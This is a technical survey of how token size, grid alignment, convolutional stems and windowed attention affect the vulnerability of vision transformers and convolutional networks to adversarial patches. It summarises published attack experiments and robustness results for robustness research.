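# How Token Size, Grid Alignment, Convolutional Stems and Windowed Attention Affect Vulnerability to Adversarial Patches

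## How vision models divide an image and how adversarial patches attack them

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The attacker leaves the rest of the image unchanged. The patch may be garish and easy for a person to spot, since the attacker wants only to change the classifier's output. Norm-bounded attacks may instead alter every pixel, but they limit the total size of the change, usually so tightly that people do not notice it.

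Image classifiers process images in different ways, which affects how much a patch can do. Some networks cut the image into separate squares and process each square as a unit, while others slide overlapping filters across it. Deeper in the network, some designs let every part of the image influence every other part within a single layer, while others let only neighbouring parts influence each other. Many papers also call the model's squares "patches", so here "patch" always means the attacker's region, and "token" means one of the model's squares or the vector that the model computes from it.

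All sizes below assume a colour image of 224×224 pixels, the usual input size for ImageNet. ImageNet contains about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Five ways of taking in an image

A convolution slides a small filter across the image and computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each stop. The distance between stops is the stride. When the stride is smaller than the filter, neighbouring stops share pixels. ResNet, the convolutional network that He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), starts with 7×7 filters at a stride of 2, so a pixel away from the edge lies under a filter at between 9 and 16 different stops. This layer produces a 112×112 grid of values. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each 3×3 neighbourhood, which reduces the grid to 56×56. Four stages of further convolutions follow, on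 progressively coarser grids, and the network averages the last grid to score the classes. The number in a name such as ResNet-50 is the number of layers.

The Vision Transformer, or ViT, has no such overlap. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to squares of an image instead of words. Cutting an image of H×W pixels into tokens of P×P pixels gives N = HW/P² tokens, so a 224×224 image with 16-pixel tokens gives 196, in a 14×14 grid. Each token starts as 768 numbers (16×16 pixels in three colours), which a learned matrix converts into a vector. The model adds a learned vector that marks the token's position. It also adds a "class token", tied to no part of the image, to the front of the sequence, and computes the class scores from that token's final state. DeiT has the same architecture as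 ViT but a training recipe that works well on ImageNet alone, whereas ViT needed far more data. DeiT's small version has 22 million parameters, close to ResNet-50's 25.5 million, which makes the two suitable for comparison.

Tokens exchange information through self-attention. For each token, the layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v by learned linear maps. The new vector for token i is a weighted average of all the values, Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ, with weights wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d), where d is the length of a key. The better key j matches query i, the more token j contributes. An attacker who controls the pixels of one token can therefore change both the content that the token passes on and the weight it receives in the averages. ViT and DeiT use global attention, which means that the average runs over the whole image in every layer.

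Global attention takes far more computation when tokens are small. With tokens of 4×4 pixels, an image would have 3,136 tokens and a layer would need about 9.8 million pairwise weights, compared with about 38,000 for ViT's 196 tokens. *Swin Transformer* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses 4×4-pixel tokens but limits attention to windows of 7×7 tokens, which gives 64 windows and about 154,000 weights. Fixed windows would divide the image into unconnected blocks, so every second layer shifts the window borders by three tokens. Tokens on opposite sides of a border in one layer can then share a window in the next. Swin-T, the smallest version in the paper, reached 81.3% accuracy on ImageNet with the shift and 80.2% without it.

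Between stages, Swin merges each 2×2 group of tokens into one. The window stays at 7×7 tokens, so its width grows from 28 pixels to 56, then 112, then 224. In the last stage, a single window covers the whole image and attention is global, but this stage has only two of Swin-T's twelve attention layers.

ConvNeXt has a token grid like Swin's but no attention. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, built it by modifying a ResNet step by step toward Swin. One step replaced ResNet's overlapping first layers with a 4×4 convolution at stride 4, which processes each 4-pixel square separately. This kind of non-overlapping first layer is called a patchify stem, and ViT and Swin also have one. The change moved accuracy from 79.4% to 79.5%. After the stem, ConvNeXt applies 7×7 depth-wise convolutions, in which each filter processes one channel (one of the parallel grids of values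 inside the network). These filters overlap, so tokens mix with their neighbours from the first block onward, with no window borders to limit the mixing.

Hybrid models keep attention but change the stem. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (Xiao, Singh and colleagues, 2021) defines a convolutional stem as several layers of overlapping convolutions, and its version ends on the same 14×14 grid as ViT's patchify stem. LeViT (Graham, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2021), a classifier designed for speed, has a stem of this type. Its four 3×3 convolutions at stride 2 each halve the grid, taking it from 224 positions across to 14. Each resulting token depends on a square 31 pixels wide, but the tokens are only 16 pixels apart, so neighbouring squares overlap by 15 pixels and the tokens don't have the sharp borders they have in ViT.

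*XCiT* (El-Nouby, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) adopted LeViT's stem but also replaced ordinary self-attention. Its attention weights relate channels to one another instead of tokens, so in that step a token affects the others only through statistics computed over the whole image. A separate pair of 3×3 convolutions carries information between adjacent tokens. Because XCiT differs from DeiT in both its stem and its attention, a gap in robustness between the two models does not show which change caused it.

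| Model | First layers | Grid after the stem | Later grids | How positions exchange information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 7×7 convolution, stride 2, then 3×3 pooling, stride 2 | 56×56 | 28×28, 14×14, 7×7 | Overlapping 3×3 convolutions |
| ViT, DeiT | 16×16 squares, no overlap | 14×14 | Unchanged | Global attention |
| Swin | 4×4 squares, no overlap | 56×56 | 28×28, 14×14, 7×7 | Attention in 7×7-token windows, shifted in alternate layers |
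| ConvNeXt | 4×4 squares, no overlap | 56×56 | 28×28, 14×14, 7×7 | 7×7 depth-wise convolutions |
| LeViT | Four 3×3 convolutions, stride 2 | 14×14 | 7×7, 4×4 | Global attention |
| XCiT | Convolutional stem as in LeViT | 14×14 | Unchanged | Attention across channels, plus 3×3 convolutions |

### The attack as an optimisation

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong its output is. A patch attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts pixels to raise the loss. Let x be the image, y its correct class, f the classifier, p the patch and m a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. The attacker then solves:

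maximise over p: Loss( f( (1 − m)·x + m·p ), y ), with every value in p between 0 and 1.

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) write the same objective with an explicit term for the patch's location. The attacker wants a wrong answer, but whether an answer is right or wrong has only two possible values, so it provides no useful gradient to follow. Attackers therefore usually maximise a smooth substitute, commonly cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class.

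The search begins with random pixels inside the mask. At each step the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which each pixel value should move to raise the loss, and shifts every value by a small fixed amount α in that direction:

p ← clip( p + α·sign(∇ₚ Loss) ),

where "clip" returns any value that has left the permitted range to its edge. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, ran 10,000 such steps of 2/255 each, or two levels on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. The method requires access to the inside of the network, because the gradient passes back through every layer. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer can raise the probability of that class instead, which makes the attack targeted.

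A 16×16 patch, the size of one ViT token, covers 256 of the image's 50,176 pixels, or 0.51%. Fooling a model with a patch this small is much harder when the same patch has to work on many images. The attacker can optimise a single-image patch separately for each image, usually at one known position. A universal patch must work on many images and usually at many positions, so the attacker maximises the average loss over a sample of images and positions. Gu and colleagues left universal patches out of their comparison because they have very low fooling rates when they cover only one token.

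Experiments also differ in how they choose the patch's location. Lovisotto and colleagues fixed it before optimising, while Croce and Hein (2022), in *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, searched for a good one. They tried 196 positions aligned with the 16-pixel token grid and 169 centred on the grid's intersections, running 20 optimisation steps at each. They then ran 480 more steps at the most promising fifth of each group, for a total of roughly 42,000 steps per image if no run ends early. Searching gives the attacker an advantage over using a fixed position, so results from the two set-ups should not be ranked together.

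How well an attacker optimises a patch can matter as much as where they place it. Lovisotto and colleagues reported that DeiT-B, a larger version of DeiT-small, still classified 13.1% of images correctly with a 16×16 patch in the top left corner. Croce and Hein reduced its accuracy to 0% by attacking the same corner with an optimiser that adapts its step size and a different loss, the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. Any measured robustness is therefore an upper bound, and a modest gap between two architectures may reflect an attack that is better suited to one of them.

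### Scores and adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under attack. Fooling rate is the share of images classified correctly without an attack that the attack turns into errors. Gu and colleagues calculate it using only images that both models under comparison classify correctly. When both scores are measured on the same set of images, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) multiplied by one minus the fooling rate. For example, a model with 80% clean accuracy and a 60% fooling rate has a robust accuracy of 32%.

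"Attack success rate" is a looser term. It usually means the fooling rate for untargeted attacks and, for targeted attacks, the share of images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. The targeted measure is stricter because errors that produce any other class do not count.

The choice of score matters most for adversarially trained models. Croce and Hein call adversarial training the most successful way to obtain robust models. During training, the developer attacks each batch of images using the network's current weights, then adjusts the weights to classify the attacked images correctly. The goal is to find weights that minimise the average of the worst loss a permitted attack can cause. Croce and Hein tested models trained against norm-bounded attacks that could change each colour value by at most 4/255. The training included no patches, so any resistance the models have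 to patches is a by-product.

Such training lowers clean accuracy. In Croce and Hein's tests, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 classified 68.2% of unattacked images correctly and the adversarially trained DeiT-small 66.4%, compared with 79.8% for an ordinary DeiT-small. An adversarially trained model can therefore have both a lower fooling rate and lower robust accuracy than an ordinary one.

### Four design questions and the evidence for them

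Four features of these networks could plausibly change how much damage a patch does:

1. Token size: does a patch of a given size do more harm when the model's tokens are large or when they are small?
2. Grid alignment: does a patch work better when its edges coincide with the token borders?
3. The stem: do overlapping convolutions in the first layers blunt the attack?
4. The reach of attention: does confining attention to windows keep the damage local?

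Published results seldom isolate one of these factors. For example, Gu and colleagues found that a single patch fools DeiT more often than ResNet, but the two networks differ in stem, grid and attention. Training is another confounder. Liu and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8% with a modern training recipe alone, before changing the architecture to develop ConvNeXt. That result concerns clean accuracy, but Gu and colleagues found that two normalisation techniques, which rescale a network's weights or internal values during training, also significantly changed how often a patch fooled a small ResNet.

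For this reason, the kind of evidence matters as much as the size of an effect. Geometry shows exactly which tokens a patch overlaps, but not whether the classifier then makes a mistake. Moving a patch around the image while testing one trained network keeps the weights constant, so a change in the fooling rate must come from the patch's position, though the pattern may be specific to that network. Comparisons of published models cover the most architectures but are the least controlled, because the models often differ in training data and recipe as well as design. Retraining a network with one component changed and the recipe held fixed comes closest to isolating the effect of a design choice, but it takes a lot of compute. When Croce and Hein adversarially trained each intermediate step between ResNet and ConvNeXt, they limited the training to 16 passes through the data, compared with 100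 for their main ConvNeXt model.

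## What the geometry of the token grid predicts

The token grid and the position of a patch determine how many pixels the attacker controls in each token. Counting these pixels can narrow the four design questions before anyone runs an attack, but any prediction derived from the counts is a hypothesis to be tested by the experiments in later sections.

### How much of a token a patch covers

On a ViT with 16-pixel tokens, an aligned 16×16 patch sets all 256 pixels of one token and none in the other 195. Moving the patch a pixels across and b pixels down, with a and b between 0 and 15, spreads it over up to four tokens, where it covers (16 − a)(16 − b), a(16 − b), (16 − a)b and ab pixels. A displacement of (8,8) gives the attacker 64 pixels in each of four tokens. A displacement of (1,1) gives 225, 15, 15 and 1, so an error of one pixel in each direction removes 12% of the main token from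 the attacker's control.

An attacker who cannot position the patch precisely will almost never align it with the token grid. A random offset is exactly aligned with probability 1/16 × 1/16 = 1/256, or 1 in 223 (196 of 43,681 positions) if the patch must fit inside a 224-pixel image. Averaged over all 256 offsets, the patch covers 144 pixels, or 56%, of the token it overlaps most. Shao (2023) objected in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* that earlier attacks on these models all assumed perfect alignment and were therefore impractical in the physical world.

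Larger patches depend less on exact placement to cover a whole token. Let P be the side of a token and s the side of the patch, both in pixels. In the worst case, the patch starts one pixel past a token border, so it covers only P − 1 pixels of that token's width and needs P more to cover the next one. A patch therefore contains a whole token at every offset only if s ≥ 2P − 1, which is 31 pixels for P = 16. For sizes from P up to that threshold, the share of offsets at which the patch contains a whole token is ((s − P + 1)/P)², or 0.4% for a 16-pixel patch, 32% for a 24-pixel patch and 100% for a 31-pixel patch.

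A 31×31 patch, the smallest that always contains a whole token, covers 1.9% of the image. The ImageNet tests of *PatchCensor* (2021), a defence that detects patches, use slightly larger 32×32 patches. The number of whole tokens these contain still depends on alignment. An aligned patch fills four tokens, while one misaligned in both directions fills one and covers parts of eight others.

Defences of this kind hide blocks of tokens and check whether the answer changes, so they require a limit on how many tokens a patch can touch. *PatchCensor* uses a limit of ⌈s/P⌉ + 1 tokens along each axis, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) derives a more general limit, ⌈(s + r − 1)/d⌉, where r is the width of the region that each unit depends on and d is the distance between neighbouring units. For ViT, r and d both equal P, and the two limits agree unless s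 is one pixel more than a multiple of P. Both give two tokens per axis for a 16-pixel patch, or four in all. The general formula also works for convolutional stems, where neighbouring regions overlap.

### Why a 16-pixel move preserves a token's content

ViT applies the same learned linear map, e = Wx + b, to the 768 pixel values x of each token, then adds the position vector pᵢ to e.

Suppose the attacker's pixels q exactly fill token i, so that its vector is Wq + b + pᵢ. If the patch moves 16 pixels to the right, q fills the next token in the same order, and that token's vector is Wq + b + pᵢ₊₁. The move changes only the position vector and which part of the original image the patch hides.

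If the patch moves one pixel instead, every value in q shifts one column to the right, and W multiplies it by different weights. The last column moves into the next token, and a column of ordinary image pixels enters on the left. The architecture doesn't tie the weights of neighbouring columns together, so the new vector may not resemble the old one at all. For example, a one-dimensional token of four pixels with weights (1, −1, 1, −1) maps the content (1, 0, 1, 0) to 2. Shifting the content by one pixel against a black background gives (0, 1, 0, 1), which maps to −2. Shifting the original content by four pixels gives 2 again, in the next token.

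A small shift changes a finely textured patch more than a smooth one. An area of uniform colour hardly changes when it moves by one pixel. Shifting a patch of independent random pixels by the same amount changes it, on average, about as much as replacing it with an unrelated random patch. The standard attack starts from random pixels and has no term that favours smoothness, so its patches are likely to be sensitive to small shifts. An attacker who optimises over many offsets at once has a reason to make patches smoother.

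In *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023) proved a related result for circular shifts of whole images, in which pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other. Before the model adds position information, shifting the image by a whole token only reorders its token vectors. Shifts along one axis therefore produce only P distinct sets of vectors. With 16-pixel tokens, shifts in two dimensions produce 256 sets, one for each possible offset from the token grid.

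Gu and colleagues gave essentially this explanation for their finding that a patch made for DeiT keeps working far more often after a 16-pixel move than after a one-pixel move. It applies only when the patch's pixels stay fixed. An attacker who optimises a new patch at the displaced position can adapt its pixels to the weights applied there, and loses only the ability to cover a single token completely.

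### One whole token or four quarters

Losing full coverage of a token does not obviously weaken the attack. Any 16 consecutive pixel columns of the image include each column position within a token exactly once, and the same holds for rows. A 16×16 patch therefore always controls each of the 256 pixel positions in a token once, and displacement only changes how many tokens those positions are spread across. If a model only summed its token vectors, the attacker could change the total by the same amounts at every offset.

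Any advantage for the aligned patch must therefore come from the nonlinear parts of the network, and attention is the obvious candidate. Attention weights depend exponentially on the query-key score q·k/√d. Suppose for simplicity that an attacker who controls a whole token can raise its score from 0 to 8, that one who controls a quarter of it can raise the score from 0 to 2, and that all other scores are 0. If we ignore the class token, one fully controlled token among 196 receives e⁸/(e⁸ + 195) = 94% of the attention, while four quarter-controlled tokens together receive 4e²/(4e² + 192) = 13%.

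Partial coverage also limits how an attacker can change a token. In the Base model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues, each token has 768 pixel values and is mapped to a vector of the same length. An attacker who controls 64 of the token's pixels sets 192 of those values, and the other 576 come from the image, so the attacker can vary the token's vector in at most 192 dimensions.

Lovisotto and colleagues simulated an attention layer and measured how much an attacker had to change one token before at least 95% of queries gave it 99% of their attention. A smaller change was enough when the weights were larger, the vectors were longer or the mean of the inputs was further from zero. Trained transformers appear to meet these conditions. In the first layer, the largest factor by which the combined query and key weights can stretch a vector was 61 for ViT-B and 175 for DeiT-B, compared with 0.8 before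 training. *STRAP-ViT* (2026), a more recent defence paper, still says that a patch works by increasing the attention its token receives.

But ordinary attacks may make little use of this weakness. Lovisotto and colleagues also found that, in ViT and DeiT, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. An attack that mostly changes values is closer to the additive case, where alignment makes no difference. Croce and Hein suggested that an attacker might gain by changing several tokens a little instead of one token completely. Whether alignment helps the attacker therefore can't be predicted from geometry alone, because it depends on whether the optimiser finds an attack that works mainly through the attention weights or the values.

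### What happens when the tokens change size

For a fixed 16×16-pixel patch, token size determines whether the attacker controls part of one token or all of several.

| Token side (pixels) | Tokens in the image | What an aligned patch fills | Whole tokens at the worst offset | Most tokens touched | Smallest patch that always contains a whole token (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 49 | A quarter of one | 0 | 4 | 63×63 |
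| 16 | 196 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 31×31 |
| 8 | 784 | 4 | 1 | 9 | 15×15 |
| 4 | 3,136 | 16 | 9 | 25 | 7×7 |

An aligned patch fills 0.51% of the tokens when tokens are 16 pixels or smaller. In the simplified attention calculation, the attacker therefore gets 94% of the attention with tokens of 16, 8 or 4 pixels, but only 13% with 32-pixel tokens. On this reasoning, the attacker's share drops sharply when tokens are larger than the patch, and shrinking tokens below the patch size mainly makes the attack less sensitive to alignment.

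The calculation assumes that full control of a small token helps an attacker as much as full control of a large one, which may be wrong. A 4×4-pixel token contains only 48 pixel values, so the attacker has less freedom in each vector, although they can set sixteen vectors. A model with smaller tokens also has different learned weights and may respond differently to the same disturbance.

Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, found vision transformers less resilient than ResNets when the attacked blocks matched the token size, but about as robust when the blocks were smaller. This early result fits the idea that the ratio of patch size to token size matters. However, they varied the size of the attack rather than the size of the tokens, and a model with larger tokens might not behave the same way.

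### What an overlapping stem changes

With a convolutional stem, an attacker cannot take over a token by filling its square, because the token also depends on pixels outside that square. Each LeViT token depends on a region 31 pixels wide, often called its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for this width. The width starts at one pixel, and each layer adds its filter width minus one, multiplied by the product of the strides of all earlier layers. Four 3×3 convolutions at stride 2 therefore give a width of 1 + 2×(1 + 2 + 4 + 8) = 31 pixels, after widths of 3, 7 and 15 at the first three layers.

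The 31-pixel regions start 16 pixels apart, so by the limit from *PatchGuard*, a 16×16 patch can reach at most ⌈(16 + 31 − 1)/16⌉ = 3 tokens along each axis. Away from the image's edges, it reaches between four and nine tokens in total, with nine at 77% of offsets. The patch supplies at most 256 of the 961 pixels (27%) in any token's region, whereas an aligned patch under a patchify stem supplies all of one token's pixels.

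The best patch position also changes. With the usual one pixel of padding around each layer's input, the regions are centred on pixels 0, 16, 32 and so on along each axis, where the borders of ViT's grid would cross. A patch aligned with ViT's grid therefore covers one quadrant of each of four regions. A patch displaced by (8,8) from that grid covers the middle of one region and the edges of eight others.

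This matters because pixels near the middle usually have more influence. Xiang and colleagues illustrated this by counting routes through two stacked filters of width 3 at stride 1. The middle pixel reaches the output by three routes and the outermost pixels by one each. The same count for the four-layer stem gives 3⁴ = 81 routes along each axis, and a centred 16-pixel patch accounts for 54 of them. In two dimensions, that is (54/81)² = 44% of the routes into one token. The patch aligned with ViT's grid supplies at most 26% of the routes into any token.

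Route counts measure influence exactly only when all the filter weights are equal, and trained weights are not. Still, *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* also describes influence as bell-shaped and concentrated in a fraction of the full region. The 27% figure therefore probably understates a well-centred patch's influence on the token, though part of the token always remains outside the attacker's control.

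Deeper stems reduce the patch's share further. The larger models of Xiao and colleagues use six 3×3 convolutions, two of them at stride 1. The same formula gives a region 55 pixels wide, and a 16×16 patch covers at most 8.5% of it.

A patch's influence can spread across the image even after the stem dilutes it. In a hybrid such as LeViT, attention can spread it immediately after the stem. It also spreads in networks without attention. Xiang and colleagues cite a receptive field 483 pixels wide for each position in ResNet-50's final grid, more than twice the width of the image. A convolutional stem also takes smaller strides, so overlap is not the only difference between the two kinds of stem. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, varied stride and overlap in retraining experiments, but tested only norm-bounded attacks.

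### How windows confine and concentrate an attack

In Swin's first stage, an aligned 16×16 patch fills a block of 4×4 tokens. If the block lies inside one window, the patch doesn't affect the other 63 windows in the first attention layer. But it fills 16 of the 49 tokens in its own window, or 33%, whereas under global attention it would fill only 0.51% of the tokens being attended to.

That concentration makes it easier for a patch to draw most of the attention within a window. If all other scores are 0, an attacker must raise the scores of the patch's 16 tokens by about 7.5 to get 90% of the attention across the whole image, but by only about 2.9 to get 90% within one window. A patch centred on a corner where four windows meet has four tokens in each, so their scores must rise by about 4.6 to get the same share. The damage could therefore depend on where the patch lies relative to the window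 borders.

| Swin stage | Token side (pixels) | Window side (pixels) | Windows in the image | Share of one window that the patch can fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 28 | 64 | 16 of 49 tokens |
| 2 | 8 | 56 | 16 | 4 of 49 tokens |
| 3 | 16 | 112 | 4 | 1 of 49 tokens |
| 4 | 32 | 224 | 1 | A quarter of 1 of 49 tokens |

The later rows describe only the squares of image directly beneath the patch, but earlier layers have already spread the patch's influence to other tokens. Influence that starts in one window in the first layer can reach a square of 14×14 tokens in the second, because the shifted windows cross the first layer's window borders. That square is 56 pixels wide and covers 6% of the image. In Swin-T, a patch near the centre can influence every token by the fifth of the twelve attention layers, and a patch in a corner can do so by the seventh. Attention in the last stage is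 global, so windows do not confine the patch's influence there.

Gu and colleagues conjectured that windows protect Swin because attention is local and because the shifts make the patch interact with different groups of tokens in different layers. If the patch's 4×4 block of tokens starts in the top-left corner of a window, the shift does split it, into groups of 9, 3, 3 and 1 tokens in the next layer. A block that starts three tokens in from the top and left edges stays whole in both layers, so this protection also depends on the patch's position.

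Windows also change the effect of moving a finished patch. A 4-pixel move preserves the content of Swin's first tokens, but Rojas-Gomez and colleagues point out that a shift changes which tokens share a window unless it is a multiple of the window size, which is 28 pixels in the first stage. A 28-pixel move changes which tokens merge into 8-pixel squares. No move within the image preserves every stage, so Swin should not show the clean 16-pixel repetition expected of ViT.

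### Predictions to test

1. **Moving a finished patch.** On ViT and DeiT, a patch should survive moves of 16 or 32 pixels better than a move of one pixel. ResNet has no 16-pixel token grid and should not show the same pattern.
2. **Optimising at each position.** On ViT and DeiT, an aligned patch should beat a displaced one if the attack works by capturing attention. If it works mainly through the values, the gap should be small.
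3. **Enlarging the patch.** Alignment should matter less as the patch approaches 31 pixels. Large universal patches should therefore tolerate random placement better than patches the size of one token.
4. **Changing the token size.** A 16×16 patch should do less harm to a model with 32-pixel tokens than to one with 16-pixel tokens. Going from 16 to 8 or 4 pixels should mainly reduce the importance of alignment.
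5. **Replacing the stem.** Overlapping convolutions should weaken a small patch and remove the advantage of aligning it with ViT's grid. Positions centred on the grid's crossings may even work better.
6. **Confining attention.** Geometry does not predict whether windows help overall, since they limit the early spread of a patch while enlarging its share of one window. It does predict that a patch inside a single first-stage window will have a different effect from one that straddles several.

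## Experiments that move the patch relative to the token grid

A patch can end up off the token grid in two ways. The attacker may optimise it for one position, only for it to appear at another because a sticker slips or a camera frames the scene differently, for instance. Or the attacker may know from the start that the position is unaligned and optimise the pixels for it. Based on the geometry, the attack should become much less effective in the first case, because the model multiplies each pixel by a different learned weight from the one it was optimised for. In the second case, the attacker gives up only full control of a single token, so the attack should weaken less.

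Researchers have tested both moving a finished patch relative to the token grid and making a patch for the new position, but later descriptions often merge the two. Shao wrote that patches for vision transformers, unlike those for convolutional networks, must line up precisely with the tokens, and cited a test in which Gu and colleagues moved finished patches by one pixel. That test can't show whether an attacker could have made a working patch for the new position, but the attack did so in a separate experiment in the same paper.

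### Moving a finished patch

Gu and colleagues used two pairs of networks trained with the same recipe, DeiT-small with ResNet-50 and DeiT-tiny with ResNet-18. They optimised each 16×16 patch for one image and one position on DeiT's token grid, then moved it without changing its pixels and counted how often it still caused an error. The table shows fooling rates in percent, with a range where horizontal and vertical moves gave different results.

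| Move | DeiT-small | DeiT-tiny | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5 | 63.3 | 30.6 | 39.4 |
| 1 pixel along one axis | 0.27–0.28 | 2.30–2.54 | 0.06 | 0.19–0.22 |
| 1 pixel along both axes | 0.21 | 2.11 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 16 pixels along one axis | 8.13–8.43 | 28.37–29.15 | 0.18–0.31 | 0.46–0.49 |
| 16 pixels along both axes | 4.97 | 21.23 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 32 pixels along one axis | 3.88–4.26 | 17.32–18.19 | 0.40–0.48 | 0.56–0.68 |

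A patch survives a 16-pixel move about 30 times better than a one-pixel move on DeiT-small and 12 times better on DeiT-tiny, as expected from the geometry of the token grid.

Moving a patch by one pixel removes nearly all of the effect gained by optimising it. Gu and colleagues also tested patches on networks they were not made for. These patches fooled DeiT-small on 0.1% to 0.3% of images and DeiT-tiny on about 2%, which is similar to the success rate of patches made for the right network but shifted by one pixel.

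A patch that has moved onto another token is effective only in comparison with one that has moved a single pixel, though the paper calls it "highly effective". After a 16-pixel move, the fooling rate on DeiT-small falls to about a seventh of the original 61.5%. On DeiT-tiny it falls to a little under half of the original 63.3%, perhaps because DeiT-tiny is easier to fool. The attack needed an average of 65 steps to succeed against DeiT-tiny and 294 against DeiT-small, so many of the patches for DeiT-tiny may have been stronger than they needed to be.

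Moving a patch by 16 pixels changes only the position vector and the part of the image that the patch hides, but it eliminates about six in seven of the attack's successes on DeiT-small, so these patches are also closely fitted to their original location. The further drop between 16 and 32 pixels is consistent with Dosovitskiy and colleagues' finding that ViT learns similar position vectors for nearby tokens, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

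The ResNet results contradict the contrast Shao draws between vision transformers and convolutional networks. Moving a single-image patch by one pixel weakens it even more on ResNet-50 than on DeiT-small. Patches that work at many positions on a convolutional network do so because the attacker optimised them over many positions.

ResNets may also be slightly sensitive to how the patch lines up with their own internal grids. For both networks and along both axes, the fooling rate is lowest after a one-pixel move, higher after 16 pixels and highest after 32. ResNet halves its grid five times between the input and the last stage, so a 32-pixel move shifts the patch by a whole number of positions on every grid. That could explain why the rates follow this order, but they are all below 0.7%, too low to help an attacker in practice.

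### A larger patch is just as sensitive

When a 16-pixel patch that fills one token moves by one pixel, it no longer fills a whole token, and the model applies different weights to its pixels. Experiments with larger patches can separate these two effects, because larger patches still fill many whole tokens after a small move.

Gu and colleagues repeated the test with patches 112 pixels wide, which cover a quarter of the image and fill 49 tokens when aligned. After a 4-pixel move along one axis, such a patch still fills 42 whole tokens, but its pixels no longer match the token positions they were made for. The moved patches fooled DeiT-small on only 5.25% to 5.75% of images, compared with 5% to 5.25% for patches of the same size made for other networks. On DeiT-tiny, the rates were about 12.6% and 12%.

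After a 16-pixel move, the fooling rate was about 35% on DeiT-small and 54% on DeiT-tiny. After a 64-pixel move, it was 18% to 22% on DeiT-small and about 31% on DeiT-tiny. On the ResNets, it stayed between 4.5% and 11.5% at every patch position, with no sign of a 16-pixel pattern. All the percentages are multiples of 0.25, which suggests a test set of about 400 images and a random error of one to three percentage points, far too small to explain the gap between 5% and 35%.

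This result limits what we can conclude from the 31-pixel threshold, the size at which a patch always contains a whole token. An attacker who optimises a patch of at least that size for an unaligned position can still control at least one token completely. A patch already optimised for a different alignment doesn't get this benefit, however large it is, so tolerance to displacement has to come from the optimisation.

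Defenders can exploit this sensitivity by moving the image instead of the patch. Khan and Krawczyk (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, built such a defence for a system that uses DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, to find defects in industrial products. Their defence shifts the image by several random amounts, scores each version and takes the median. They credit Gu and colleagues with the idea but tested it against norm-bounded attacks on the whole image, so their results don't replicate the patch experiment. They also combined the shifts with a network that cleans up the token vectors, and their main reported gains come from the combination. An attacker who knows about the shifts can optimise over them, so the outcome again depends on whether the attacker can prepare for the displacement.

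### Optimising a new patch at an unaligned position

Misalignment lowers the fooling rate much less when the attacker can optimise the patch for the position it will occupy. Gu and colleagues placed 16×16 patches at random, so that a patch could cover parts of several tokens, and optimised each one in place. The fooling rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% for aligned patches to 47.9%. This is a loss of about a fifth of the attacker's successes, whereas moving a finished patch by one pixel eliminated more than 99% of them. They report that DeiT was still more vulnerable than ResNet under random placement.

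They argue that the drop occurs because a patch controlling only part of a token is less able to mislead attention. The geometry supports this explanation, since one fully controlled token can draw far more attention than four partly controlled ones. But the experiment measured errors, not attention, so it can't rule out other causes. Lovisotto and colleagues designed losses that target attention directly, but these losses assume that the patch is aligned with the model's tokens. Running a similar attack at unaligned positions would test the explanation more directly.

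Croce and Hein compared aligned and unaligned patches more systematically. They centred their unaligned patches on the crossings of the token grid, so that each 16-pixel patch covered a quarter of each of four tokens and was as far from alignment as possible. They first ran 100 optimisation steps at each of the 196 aligned and 169 unaligned positions, using the margin loss (the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct one). Aligned patches reached much higher losses than unaligned ones on DeiT-small, but there was no particular difference on ResNet-50 or XCiT-small.

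They then ran their two-stage greedy search over both kinds of position. The table gives robust accuracy (%) on 1,000 images. In the last column, an image counts as robust only if it withstood both kinds of patch.

| Model | Training | Aligned | Unaligned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-small | Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| XCiT-small | Ordinary | 6.7 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | Under 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
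| DeiT-small | Adversarial | 24.7 | 22.5 | 21.4 |
| XCiT-small | Adversarial | 20.4 | 20.1 | 18.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 15.3 | 17.4 | 14.5 |

DeiT-small's accuracy fell to zero whether or not the patch was aligned with the token grid, even though aligned patches produced a higher loss. The margin loss is positive whenever a wrong class scores higher than the correct one, so an image with a positive loss counts as one error, however large the loss.

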